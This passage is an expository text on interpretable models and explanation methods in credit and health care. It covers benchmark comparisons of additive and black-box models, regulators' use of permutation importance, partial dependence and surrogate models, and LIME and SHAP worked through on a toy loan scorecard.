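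A simpler program, trained on the same data, had meanwhile learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about this at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Because asthma is so dangerous in combination with pneumonia, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the model would have treated them as low-risk and perhaps sent them home.

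The team could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also receive unusually intensive care. They chose logistic regression for use on patients, although it was less accurate.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an additive model with 10 pairwise terms. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time an expert could see the effect on a graph and delete or redraw the curve. In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, perhaps for the same reason. The heart-rate graph revealed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for "normal or not measured".

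The model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Part of the gain came from not fixing the shape of the curves in advance. When the researchers replaced exact values such as age with ranges that medical experts had chosen, the AUC fell by about 0.01.

No accuracy test on these data could have exposed the asthma problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model gained accuracy by predicting that asthmatics would survive. Correcting the curve may have lowered the measured accuracy while making the model safer. Reading the model helped because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. They might not have noticed a misleading curve for an obscure blood value.

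### Whether readable models predict worse

Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of late payments, once someone has prepared the features properly. At least for such data, Rudin rejects as a myth the common assumption in the field that a readable model must be less accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about tables and concludes that high-stakes decisions should rely on an interpretable model if possible, rather than a black box with an explanation added.

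One of Rudin's main examples is a 2018 FICO competition that required entrants to build a black box that predicted loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. By Rudin's account, interpretable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

A much larger test has since included those data. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran 16 types of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. The table gives some of their results after tuning. The figures are AUC, except in the last row, which gives the typical size of the error, so lower is better there.

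| Dataset | Explainable boosting machine | Best single model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveMeSomeCredit (consumer loans) | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.841 |
| HELOC (FICO's home-equity credit data) | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| Credit card default | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.745 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.964 | 0.981 | 0.891 |
| Response to coupons offered in a car | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.735 |
| Employee access at Amazon | 0.842 | 0.883 | 0.851 |
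| Protein measurements (error) | 4.23 | 2.91 | 5.14 |

On the three consumer credit datasets, the explainable boosting machine comes within 0.004 of the best model, which means that out of 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad borrower, the best model ranks at most about four more pairs correctly. The tuned figures come from averaging several machines, which are harder to read than one, but with default settings the machine scores at most 0.001 lower on any of the three datasets. The linear model, which is closest to a traditional scorecard, does clearly worse, trailing the best model by 0.043 on credit card default. Rudin's claim therefore holds up well in consumer credit for additive models, but not for every model simple enough to print on a card.

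The additive model does much worse on some other datasets. Even the linear model beats it on the Amazon data, and its error on the protein data is 45% larger than the best model's. Over all 51 datasets, its Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, is 1,292, against 1,569 for the leader, a tuned neural network, and 919 for the linear model. With that gap, the leader should beat the additive model on about five datasets out of six. However, the rating counts only wins, not their margins, so a lead of 0.002 on credit data counts as much as a large lead on protein data.

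The leaders have changed since then. *Pretrained tabular models* are neural networks that a company trains once, largely on artificial tables. A lender would give such a model its past loans and the new application, and get a prediction without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo of 1,910 for the company's strongest version on the same 51 datasets, against 1,404 for a tuned version of LightGBM, a popular program that builds boosted trees. These ratings are not comparable with those of 2025, and the company's tables leave out explainable boosting machines. But LightGBM already ranked above those machines in 2025, so the average gap between readable models and the best black boxes has probably grown.

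The accuracy gap may not have grown much in credit. Erickson and colleagues included an earlier pretrained model, TabICL, which scored 0.866, 0.800 and 0.788 on the three credit datasets, hardly more than the additive model. Their benchmark also leaves out tasks in which the test cases come later than the training cases, as they always do for a lender, which trains on old loans and judges new applicants. Prior Labs tested its model on a second benchmark that includes such tasks and found that heavily tuned conventional neural networks still did best on them, though by a smaller margin than before.

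Two other studies from 2026 found near ties. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with nine alternatives on health survey data. On one set of features, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for the boosted-tree program CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL. It took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor. As the title suggests, the choice of model mattered less than *leakage*, in which some features reveal the answer the model is supposed to predict.

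*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.9188 for the explainable boosting machine over 40 datasets, just ahead of LightGBM at 0.9174. That lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, the published averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001. More compact readable models scored 0.007 to 0.014 below the explainable boosting machine. As with the linear model in credit, requiring a model to be compact lowers accuracy more than requiring it to be readable in the looser sense, which allows an additive model with dozens of graphs.

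No single interpretable model is best for every dataset. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities. In yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a borrower will default, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next, and the researchers could not predict it from the properties of the data. Methods that search for very small models took much longer to train. The study did not include black-box models, but it describes Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

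A lender would therefore probably lose a few thousandths of AUC by using an additive model. That may still matter to a bank with millions of customers, and none of these benchmarks measures the loss in money or in the number of people wrongly refused loans.

### Why near ties are common

Rudin's explanation for these small gaps is that limited data rarely singles out one best model. Usually a whole set of models comes close to the best accuracy. Rudin calls this the *Rashomon set*, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model, though that model may be hard to find.

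This argument is about what is likely, and both benchmark results fit it. On the HELOC data, 14 of the 16 types of model scored between 0.793 and 0.801, although they work in very different ways. On the protein data, the best models were far ahead of most others, which suggests a smaller set of equally good models and gives less reason to expect a simple one among them. When many models are equally good, a lender's choice among them can decide whether a particular person gets a loan, which may give that person grounds to challenge the decision.

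Rudin also objects to judging models on a fixed dataset, because in practice developers can correct their data and try again. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Larger improvements came when the team read its models, found mistakes in the data and in its own assumptions, and fixed them. The pneumonia study supports this view. How often the view holds is harder to say, because benchmarks cannot measure improvements that depend on a person noticing a problem.

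### Where readability runs out

A model with a readable form can still be too long to read in full. The hospital readmission model has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. They noted that in practice usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. An additive model with hundreds of features can therefore still explain single decisions exactly, but people are unlikely to check all of it for another rule like the asthma one.

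Another difficulty is that a model is no more readable than its least readable input. Suppose the lender replaced the card-use question with a score from a credit bureau and took off 40 points if that score was low. The table would be just as short and still accurate, but the applicant would learn only that the bureau had given her a low score, not why. In the EU, the *SCHUFA* judgment may allow her to ask the bureau for an explanation.

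Photographs and free text don't have columns that each mean something, so a rule such as "take off 10 points if pixel 4,012 is dark" would be short but useless. Rudin argues that developers can still build interpretable networks for images, and describes one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical heads or feathers from its training photographs. It was about as accurate as the network the researchers derived it from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but not how it calculated their similarity.

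### What a regulator and an applicant get

A regulator with the loan table can work out the result for any applicant and see which facts count. She can calculate that the lender refuses 8% of the population, those with both a late payment and high card use, and test the effect of a different pass mark. She can also see which facts the table leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. The table does not give the reasons behind its numbers, so the regulator still needs the provider's documentation.

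Rudin proposes two ways the law could use interpretable models. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule looks more practical given the benchmark results, because "equally well" would depend on differences of 0.002. Under the weaker rule, the regulator would also see how much accuracy the lender gains by using a black box.

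A company that sells predictions from a secret formula has reason to resist interpretable models, because it may lose its business if three published rules predict equally well. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS suggests that people could understand the score if its owner published it. Companies also argue that loan applicants would manipulate a public formula. Rudin replies that in a well-designed score, applicants gain points by becoming better borrowers. This reply is more convincing for a feature like paying on time than for one that is only correlated with repayment.

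The applicant gets her column of the table. She can add up the points, see that her job made no difference to the decision, and check each entry against her records. If the late payment was a bank's error, she can show that she qualifies for the loan under the lender's own rule. For a larger additive model, the lender would have to select and describe the terms that mattered in her case, because dozens of graphs would hardly satisfy the CJEU's requirement that explanations be concise and intelligible.

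She may also find that the lender applied the rule correctly but that the rule itself is unfair. The three-rule list from Florida predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no criminal record, but not for a woman of the same age with no record. Rudin mentions a 1928 parole score that penalized prisoners for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Its users could read every item and still used them to judge people.

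## What can an explanation of the whole model tell a regulator?

A regulator can study a lender's black-box model by submitting cases and examining the scores, even though she has no table of points to read. A global explanation condenses many such results into a few numbers, a graph or a short set of rules. Regulators mainly want to know which features affect the score, in which direction each one moves it, and whether a harmless-looking feature is a proxy for a protected trait such as ethnicity or age. To apply these methods to the loan case, suppose the lender keeps its formula secret but lets the regulator submit any applicant she likes.

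### Which data matter

*Permutation importance* measures how much a model relies on a feature by spoiling that feature. The analyst runs the model on a set of real cases and records the average error. She then shuffles one column, so that each applicant receives, say, the late-payment entry of another applicant picked at random, while the rest of the file stays as it was. She runs the model again and calculates

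importance = average error after shuffling − average error before shuffling

Then she restores the column and moves on to the next feature.

In the loan case, the regulator can treat the lender's own decisions as correct and count how many change when she shuffles one input. Shuffling late payments changes 12.8% of decisions, shuffling card use changes 9.6%, and shuffling time in the job changes none. The model does use time in the job, but the 10 points for a short time never decide a loan. They would matter if the lender also used the score to set interest rates. The regulator therefore has to decide whether she cares about scores or decisions before she runs the test.

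*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes that permutation importance does not show whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction. A lender that rewarded late payments instead of penalising them could get the same 12.8%. The result also holds only for the model she tested. Another model may be just as accurate but rely on different features, so a lender that retrains its model needs a new test.

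### In which direction

*Partial dependence* shows how the average score moves with one feature. The analyst gives every applicant in the sample the same value of that feature, leaves the rest of each file alone, and averages the scores:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(v, rest of applicant i's file)

Here f is the model, v is the chosen value and n is the number of applicants. Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. In credit, the curve can reveal a relationship that makes no economic sense. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* explains that lenders normally expect a higher income not to raise the risk of default, but that in boosted trees trained without constraints, the predicted risk may rise with income over some ranges and fall over others.

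For card use in the loan case, the curve has only two points. If everyone had high card use, the average score would be 77, and if everyone had low card use it would be 93. The average effect of high card use is therefore −16. Yet high card use costs 10 points for the 80% of people without a late payment and 40 points for the 20% with one:

0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−40) = −16

So the average doesn't match the effect on any applicant. It shows the regulator the right direction, but understates the effect of card use on late payers, the only applicants whose loans depend on it.

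She can find the hidden combination by drawing a separate line for each applicant, called an *individual conditional expectation* curve, instead of one average line. In the loan case, these curves would fall into two groups, one dropping by 10 points and the other by 40. But with thousands of applicants and hundreds of features, somebody still has to notice the groups and work out what separates them.

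### Features that move together

The three facts in the loan case are independent, but facts in real data seldom are, so shuffling one column without regard to the others can produce people who could not exist. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The training data contain nobody like that, so the model's output for them is close to arbitrary, but it still counts towards the result. Partial dependence has the same weakness, because it gives everyone the same value for a feature regardless of the rest of their file. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends it only for independent features.

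*Accumulated local effects* avoid most impossible cases by making only small changes to real ones. The analyst divides the feature's range into narrow bands. For the people in each band, she calculates the score at the band's upper and lower edges and averages the difference. Adding up these differences from the lowest band gives the curve:

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [f(upper edge of k, rest of i) − f(lower edge of k, rest of i)] − constant

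The first sum covers the bands k up to the value v, the second covers the nₖ people in each band, and the constant shifts the curve so that its average is zero.

Suppose the regulator has card use as a percentage, and one band runs from 45% to 55%. If a fifth of the people in that band have paid late, as in the whole population, the accumulated local effects curve falls by 16 points there, the same as partial dependence. If half of them have paid late, the curve falls by 25 points, while partial dependence still gives 16 because it averages over everybody. The 25 describes people near the limit better, but it is still an average of a 40-point fall for people who have paid late and a 10-point fall for those who haven't, so accumulated local effects can also hide combinations of features.

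Analysts can correct permutation importance in a similar way by shuffling a feature only among people who are otherwise alike. *TRIP* (2025) compared this conditional version with the ordinary one on simulated data in which two features were correlated and the rest were independent. The two methods gave similar results for the independent features, but the ordinary one gave the correlated pair much higher importance. However, the conditional version can badly understate the importance of highly correlated features, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

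For example, suppose the lender records both card use and card balance, and the two nearly always move together. Among people with the same balance, card use hardly varies, so shuffling it within that group changes little. The same is true of balance among people with the same card use. Both features would seem unimportant even if together they determined most decisions. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a more careful procedure. It converts the data to a scale that keeps the results within the range of real values, then predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the part that the prediction misses. This avoids most impossible combinations of values, but by design it measures only what a feature adds to the others.

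Conditional importance shows roughly how much accuracy the lender would lose by dropping the feature and retraining the model. Ordinary importance comes closer to showing what the present model uses, but it tests the model on some people who are unlikely to exist. A regulator looking for discrimination usually needs ordinary importance, and this problem is most serious for her because a proxy for a protected trait is by definition correlated with that trait.

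### A simple copy of a complex model

An analyst can study all the features together by training a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the black box. She collects a sample of cases, records the black box's score for each, and fits a scorecard or a tree to those scores. She does not use the data on who repaid, because the surrogate must also copy the black box's mistakes.

For the loan model, the scorecard without combinations that comes closest on average, measured by squared error, is

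surrogate score = 102.4 − 32L − 16C − 10J

It accounts for 88% of the variation in the true scores and gives the same decision as the model for 96.4% of applicants. For people without a late payment, every decision is right. The errors all concern late payers:

| Applicant with a late payment | Share of population | True score | Surrogate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low card use, two years or more in job | 8.4% | 80 | 70.4 |
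| Low card use, short time in job | 3.6% | 70 | 60.4 |
| High card use, two years or more in job | 5.6% | 40 | 54.4 |
| High card use, short time in job | 2.4% | 30 | 44.4 |

The surrogate wrongly refuses everyone in the second row. The refused applicant is in the last row, and lower card use would move her to the second. She would then have scored exactly 70 points and received the loan from the lender, but the surrogate gives her 60.4 and would still refuse her.

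The lender refuses only 8% of people, so a surrogate that approved everyone would agree with it 92% of the time. This makes the 96.4% figure less impressive than it sounds. Among late payers, the scorecard gets 18% of decisions wrong. A regulator should therefore ask how well a surrogate agrees with the model among people the model refuses or nearly refuses, as well as overall.

A lender that used such a copy to write its refusal letters could give false reasons. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports that the American consumer bureau warned in a 2022 circular that explanations based on "approximate models" might not be accurate enough for Regulation B. The bureau has since withdrawn the circular.

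*Rule extraction* produces a set of "if" statements instead of a sum. One common method trains a decision tree on the black box's decisions and turns each path through the tree into a rule. *ReasonX* (2026) describes how to give each end point of such a tree a fidelity score, which is the estimated probability that the black box would give the same answer there. Suppose the regulator limits the tree to one question, about late payments. The tree approves everyone, since the lender approves 60% of late payers, but she can tell from the 60% score at the late payers' end point that something is missing. Adding a second question, about card use, gives the two-question tree from the last section, which matches every decision.

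The tree works here because it can express a combination, which the scorecard cannot. A model with hundreds of features may need far more rules than anyone can read.

### How stable and complete the copies are

A surrogate can also change when the analyst draws a different sample. *φ-Table* (2025) tested this by refitting surrogates on 50 random resamples of the same data and comparing the coefficients. On California house-price data, the surrogate was moderately faithful, but its coefficients varied more than on any other dataset. On two engineering datasets, the surrogates were also only moderately faithful, but their coefficients were stable. A regulator therefore has to check both faithfulness and stability, since she cannot infer one from the other.

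Surrogate trees have a particularly poor reputation for stability. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated common methods from 1 to 5. For stability, they gave surrogate trees a 1, RuleFit (which combines rules from many trees) a 3, and partial dependence a 4. The ratings are the researchers' judgements from the literature, not measurements, so at best they rank the methods.

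Liu and Yang (2026) ran a more direct test in medicine, described in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated risk for a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some contained an implausible jump, for example at a certain age. An OpenAI language model, GPT-6 Astra, then audited all 32 models three times each. Much like the regulator in the loan case, it could submit patient details and see the predictions. It did not know about the planted flaws.

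The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but its designers knew which kinds to look for. The auditor's surrogates were also faithful to the models, accounting for an average of 97.6% of the variation in their outputs, against 95.9% for surrogates that followed a standard recipe. But they used a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the standard surrogates. Part of the gain in faithfulness came from these extra terms, which make the surrogates harder to read.

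The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. The researchers could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of these failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the reports that failed described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. A regulator with access only to predictions can evidently discover serious faults, provided that someone checks each finding against the model before accusing the lender.

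### Looking for a proxy

None of these methods detects a proxy by itself. Lenders generally leave protected traits out of their models, so there will be no importance score or curve for ethnicity. The regulator needs data on the trait from another source. She can then find which features best predict it and examine how the model uses them.

In the loan case, time in the job is the obvious feature to check for age discrimination, because young people tend to have less of it. Partial dependence shows that a short time in the job lowers the score by 10 points, but permutation importance shows that the feature changes no decisions at the present pass mark. The surrogate scorecard would mislead the regulator here, because it refuses late payers with low card use if they are new in their jobs and approves them if they are not. She might then accuse the lender of a form of age discrimination that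 does not occur in its model's decisions.

### What a regulator should ask for

A regulator with limited time can ask for only a few facts about a model with hundreds of features. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) treats the choice of those facts as an economic problem. A lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator also has other concerns, such as equal treatment of ethnic groups. The regulator can understand only a short linear summary of the model, similar to the surrogate scorecard. She can require the summary's coefficients to take certain values, but the lender is free to choose the rest of the model.

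In one of their examples, an employer lets a manager build a model to screen applicants but asks only how it treats college degrees. The manager makes the model treat degrees as the employer wishes, but can still have it penalise gaps in a CV, which may be more common among women. The conflict between employer and manager is over these gaps, even though degrees may well explain more of the scores.

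The economists conclude from this that a regulator should permit complex models if the difference between what she wants and what the lender wants is easier to summarise than her own ideal model. They also conclude that the summary should cover the features most closely related to that difference, which they call a *targeted* explanation. Most explanation tools are instead designed to describe as much of the model's average behaviour as possible, which they call an *agnostic* explanation. In the loan case, an agnostic summary limited to one feature would cover late payments, since they account for most of the variation in scores. A regulator worried about age would instead ask for a targeted summary covering time in the job.

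They tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit files from people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees and 518 features to predict default, and the simple one was a linear regression on five features. The lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. Because credit files do not record ethnicity, the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. The table shows how much more often the lender would approve applicants from the majority, and how large its prediction errors were:

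| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unconstrained | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with an agnostic explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

With a targeted explanation, the complex model was more accurate than the simple one, and its approvals were more equal. In a second test, where the regulator was concerned about losses in a recession, the choice of explanation mattered much less. The error in the recession scenario was 0.1564 with the agnostic explanation and 0.1555 with the targeted one, compared with 0.1778 for the unconstrained model and 0.1959 for the simple one.

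The gap closed because the regulator dictated coefficients and the lender adjusted its model to match, which is a broad use of the word "explanation". A report that only disclosed the coefficients would have changed nothing. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does. In practice the lender knows more, and it might look for other ways to favour the same people while still matching the five coefficients.

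People who, like Rudin, would require simple models can object to the comparison, because a linear regression on five of 518 features is a very weak baseline. Blattner and colleagues did not test an additive model, the kind that nearly matched the best black boxes on the credit data in the last section. The 2024 version of their abstract makes the argument conditional on complex models performing "sufficiently better" than simple ones, which may not hold in consumer credit.

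Their point about targeting still holds despite the objection. The simple model still approved majority applicants more often, by 1.79 points, even though anyone could read all five of its coefficients. A regulator with a fully readable model would still have to know which features to be suspicious of. The advantage of the readable model is that she could later check another feature without asking the lender for a new summary.

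The two sides also differ over when the regulator should step in. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) favours rules that apply after training but before use. A ban on complex models has to be written before anyone knows what the data will show, and a penalty for bad results may punish a lender for an economic downturn. Inspecting the finished model avoids both problems and can prevent harm, but it takes more work. The regulator could save effort by inspecting closely only after the results give cause for concern, though by then some applicants will have been harmed.

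### What financial supervisors say

Bank supervisors care about explanations partly because a bank that misunderstands its own model can lose money. The most detailed recent discussion is *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements, owned by central banks. Writing in their own names, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues list the faults of existing techniques, including inaccuracy and instability, and suggest that banks use several together. Banks already use summed attributions for single decisions, among other tools, to understand their models.

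They would first have developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one. This is close to Rudin's weaker proposal. They go further than Rudin would by suggesting that supervisors could allow a model that falls somewhat short of the usual standard of explanation if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The bank would have to accept safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme conditions. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit their use to certain risks or set a minimum for the amount they calculate.

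Insurance supervisors have been more favourable to simple models. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a 2025 paper from the international standard-setting body for insurance says that insurers could use only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional models. It also suggests that insurers consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. A Canadian supervisor, in a joint report with a research institute, had already questioned whether complex models always predict better.

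Supervisors are also trying to build their own tools. In August 2025 the Bank for International Settlements announced Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025), the project will build prototypes that make the logic of banks' models easier to follow.

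In the United States, the current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April together with the other two federal bank supervisors. It replaces guidance from 2011 and mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Like the old guidance, it calls for "effective challenge", meaning that independent experts examine a model critically and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks should check whether a model's design makes sense, and where theory offers little help, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. The guidance does not specify which measures to use or how faithful they must be.

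The agencies also say that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, although they may still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

The agencies withdrew several older documents at the same time. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists among them a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and the model-risk handbook of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook's 2021 edition as an example of explicit rules, because examiners following it had to consider whether a model's explainability suited its use. American banks now have more freedom to decide what counts as an adequate explanation of a whole model, but they must still give each refused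 applicant accurate reasons, which an average over all applicants cannot supply.

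## How is one decision explained by scoring its inputs?

A lender that must tell an applicant why it refused her can calculate a *feature attribution*, which is a number for each feature's share in her score, and report the features with the largest numbers. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, only need to run the model on made-up cases, so they work on any type of model. Both give plausible numbers for the toy loan, but the user must first make several choices, and a different choice can change which feature is reported as the main reason for the refusal.

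### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

A surrogate model for everyone can be wrong about the few people whom the lender refuses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a surrogate to the neighbourhood of one case instead. Their method, LIME, has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the applicant's file and change some facts in each at random.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the output.
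3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a few features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black box's output for a copy z, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros that records which of the original facts the copy keeps. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the explanation short, for instance by limiting it to ten features. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

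In the toy case there are only eight possible copies, since each of the applicant's three marks is either kept or removed. Suppose that every removed mark halves a copy's weight. The best linear fit is then

113.3 − 40L − 30C − 10J

The late payment ranks first, followed by card use and time in the job. The fit gives the applicant 33.3 points instead of 30, because a plain sum cannot reproduce the extra deduction for two marks together. The coefficients also depend on the neighbourhood's width, σ, and the lender's data don't determine the right width. With a very narrow neighbourhood, the coefficients for the late payment and card use approach −50 and −40. With equal weights for all eight copies, they are −35 and −25.

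LIME can expose a bad model quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy, and found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. Explaining one output of a model with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, no linear explanation may be faithful. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the altered copies and telling the user the result.

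With more than a few features, LIME has to draw its copies at random, so a second run on the same applicant can produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME 1 out of 5 for stability in their ratings of explanation methods, partly because of this sampling.

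### Shapley values: an average over every order

SHAP builds on game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint profit among players who contribute more together than separately. In the loan case, the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and the score of a *baseline*, the case the method compares her with.

Take an applicant with no marks, who scores 100, as the baseline. Add the refused applicant's marks one at a time until the score reaches 30, and note how much each mark costs when it is added. A late payment costs 20 points if it comes before the high card use and 50 if it comes after, because the second of the two marks triggers the extra 30. There are six possible orders, and the Shapley value is the average over all of them:

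| Order of adding the marks | Late payment | Card use | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment before card use (three orders) | −20 | −40 | −10 |
| Card use before late payment (three orders) | −50 | −10 | −10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −35 | −25 | −10 |

The three values add up to −70, the whole gap, and the two interacting marks share the extra 30 points equally. The general formula for feature i is

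φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features other than i, where |S| is the number of features in S and M is the total number of features. The *value function* v(S) gives the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the M features in which exactly those in S come before i.

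Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and gave a theoretical argument for this way of dividing the gap. They considered all methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, and required three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the attributions and the baseline score add up exactly to the applicant's score. LIME's 33.3 fails this test.
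- *Missingness*: a feature that is missing from the case gets an attribution of zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

Only the Shapley value has all three properties. The theorem takes the value function as given, so a lender has to choose which gap to explain before using the Shapley value to divide it among the features.

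### How SHAP estimates the values

Exact calculation becomes impractical as features are added, because each one doubles the number of groups. Twenty features give more than a million. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other people's files and averages the resulting scores.

One version, Kernel SHAP, finds the attributions with a weighted linear fit like LIME's, but the theory dictates the weights. A copy that keeps |z′| of the applicant's M features gets the weight

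(M − 1) / [ (M choose |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

Copies that keep all the features or none have infinite weight, so the fit must exactly match the applicant's score and the baseline's. In the toy case, the six other copies have equal weights, and the fit gives −35, −25 and −10 again. With many features, the program uses only a sample of the copies, so the result is an estimate. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) adapts SHAP to models built from many decision trees, a common type in credit scoring, and shows that an older method for such models lacks consistency.

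Lundberg and Lee note that for a plain scorecard with independent features, each feature's attribution can be calculated without estimation, as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The commentary on Regulation B suggests the same comparison with average applicants. SHAP therefore adds nothing to what lenders could already do with a traditional scorecard, but it is useful where features interact.

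Researchers disagree about how SHAP should fill in missing features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) contrast two main options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The *interventional* option draws the missing values without regard to the known features, while the *conditional* option draws them only from people who share those features. The two give the same results only if the features are independent.

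Suppose the lender's files also contain a card balance, which is high exactly when card use is high but does not appear in the formula. The interventional option gives the balance an attribution of zero, while the conditional option gives it the same attribution as card use, because knowing one reveals the other. An adverse action notice may list only factors that the creditor actually scored, so citing the balance there would be a mistake. The interventional option avoids this mistake but, like permutation importance, tests the model on people who could not exist.

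### A new baseline can change the main reason

Only the baseline differs between the rows of this table. The applicant, her score of 30 and the model stay the same.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Late payment | Card use | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with no marks | 100 | −35 | −25 | −10 |
| Average of the whole population | 86.6 | −32.8 | −16.8 | −7 |
| Accepted applicant with only a late payment | 80 | 0 | −40 | −10 |
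| Accepted applicant with high card use and a short time in the job | 80 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted applicant with a late payment and a short time in the job | 70 | 0 | −40 | 0 |

Every row is correct. The late payment is the main reason she scored lower than someone with a clean record, but it cannot explain why she scored lower than another late payer. The model rates the two accepted applicants with 80 points equally, yet comparing her with each of them gives opposite answers about the late payment. A feature can also have an attribution of zero and still have affected her result. Her late payment gets zero when she is compared with the other late payer, although without it she would have scored 80 and received the loan.

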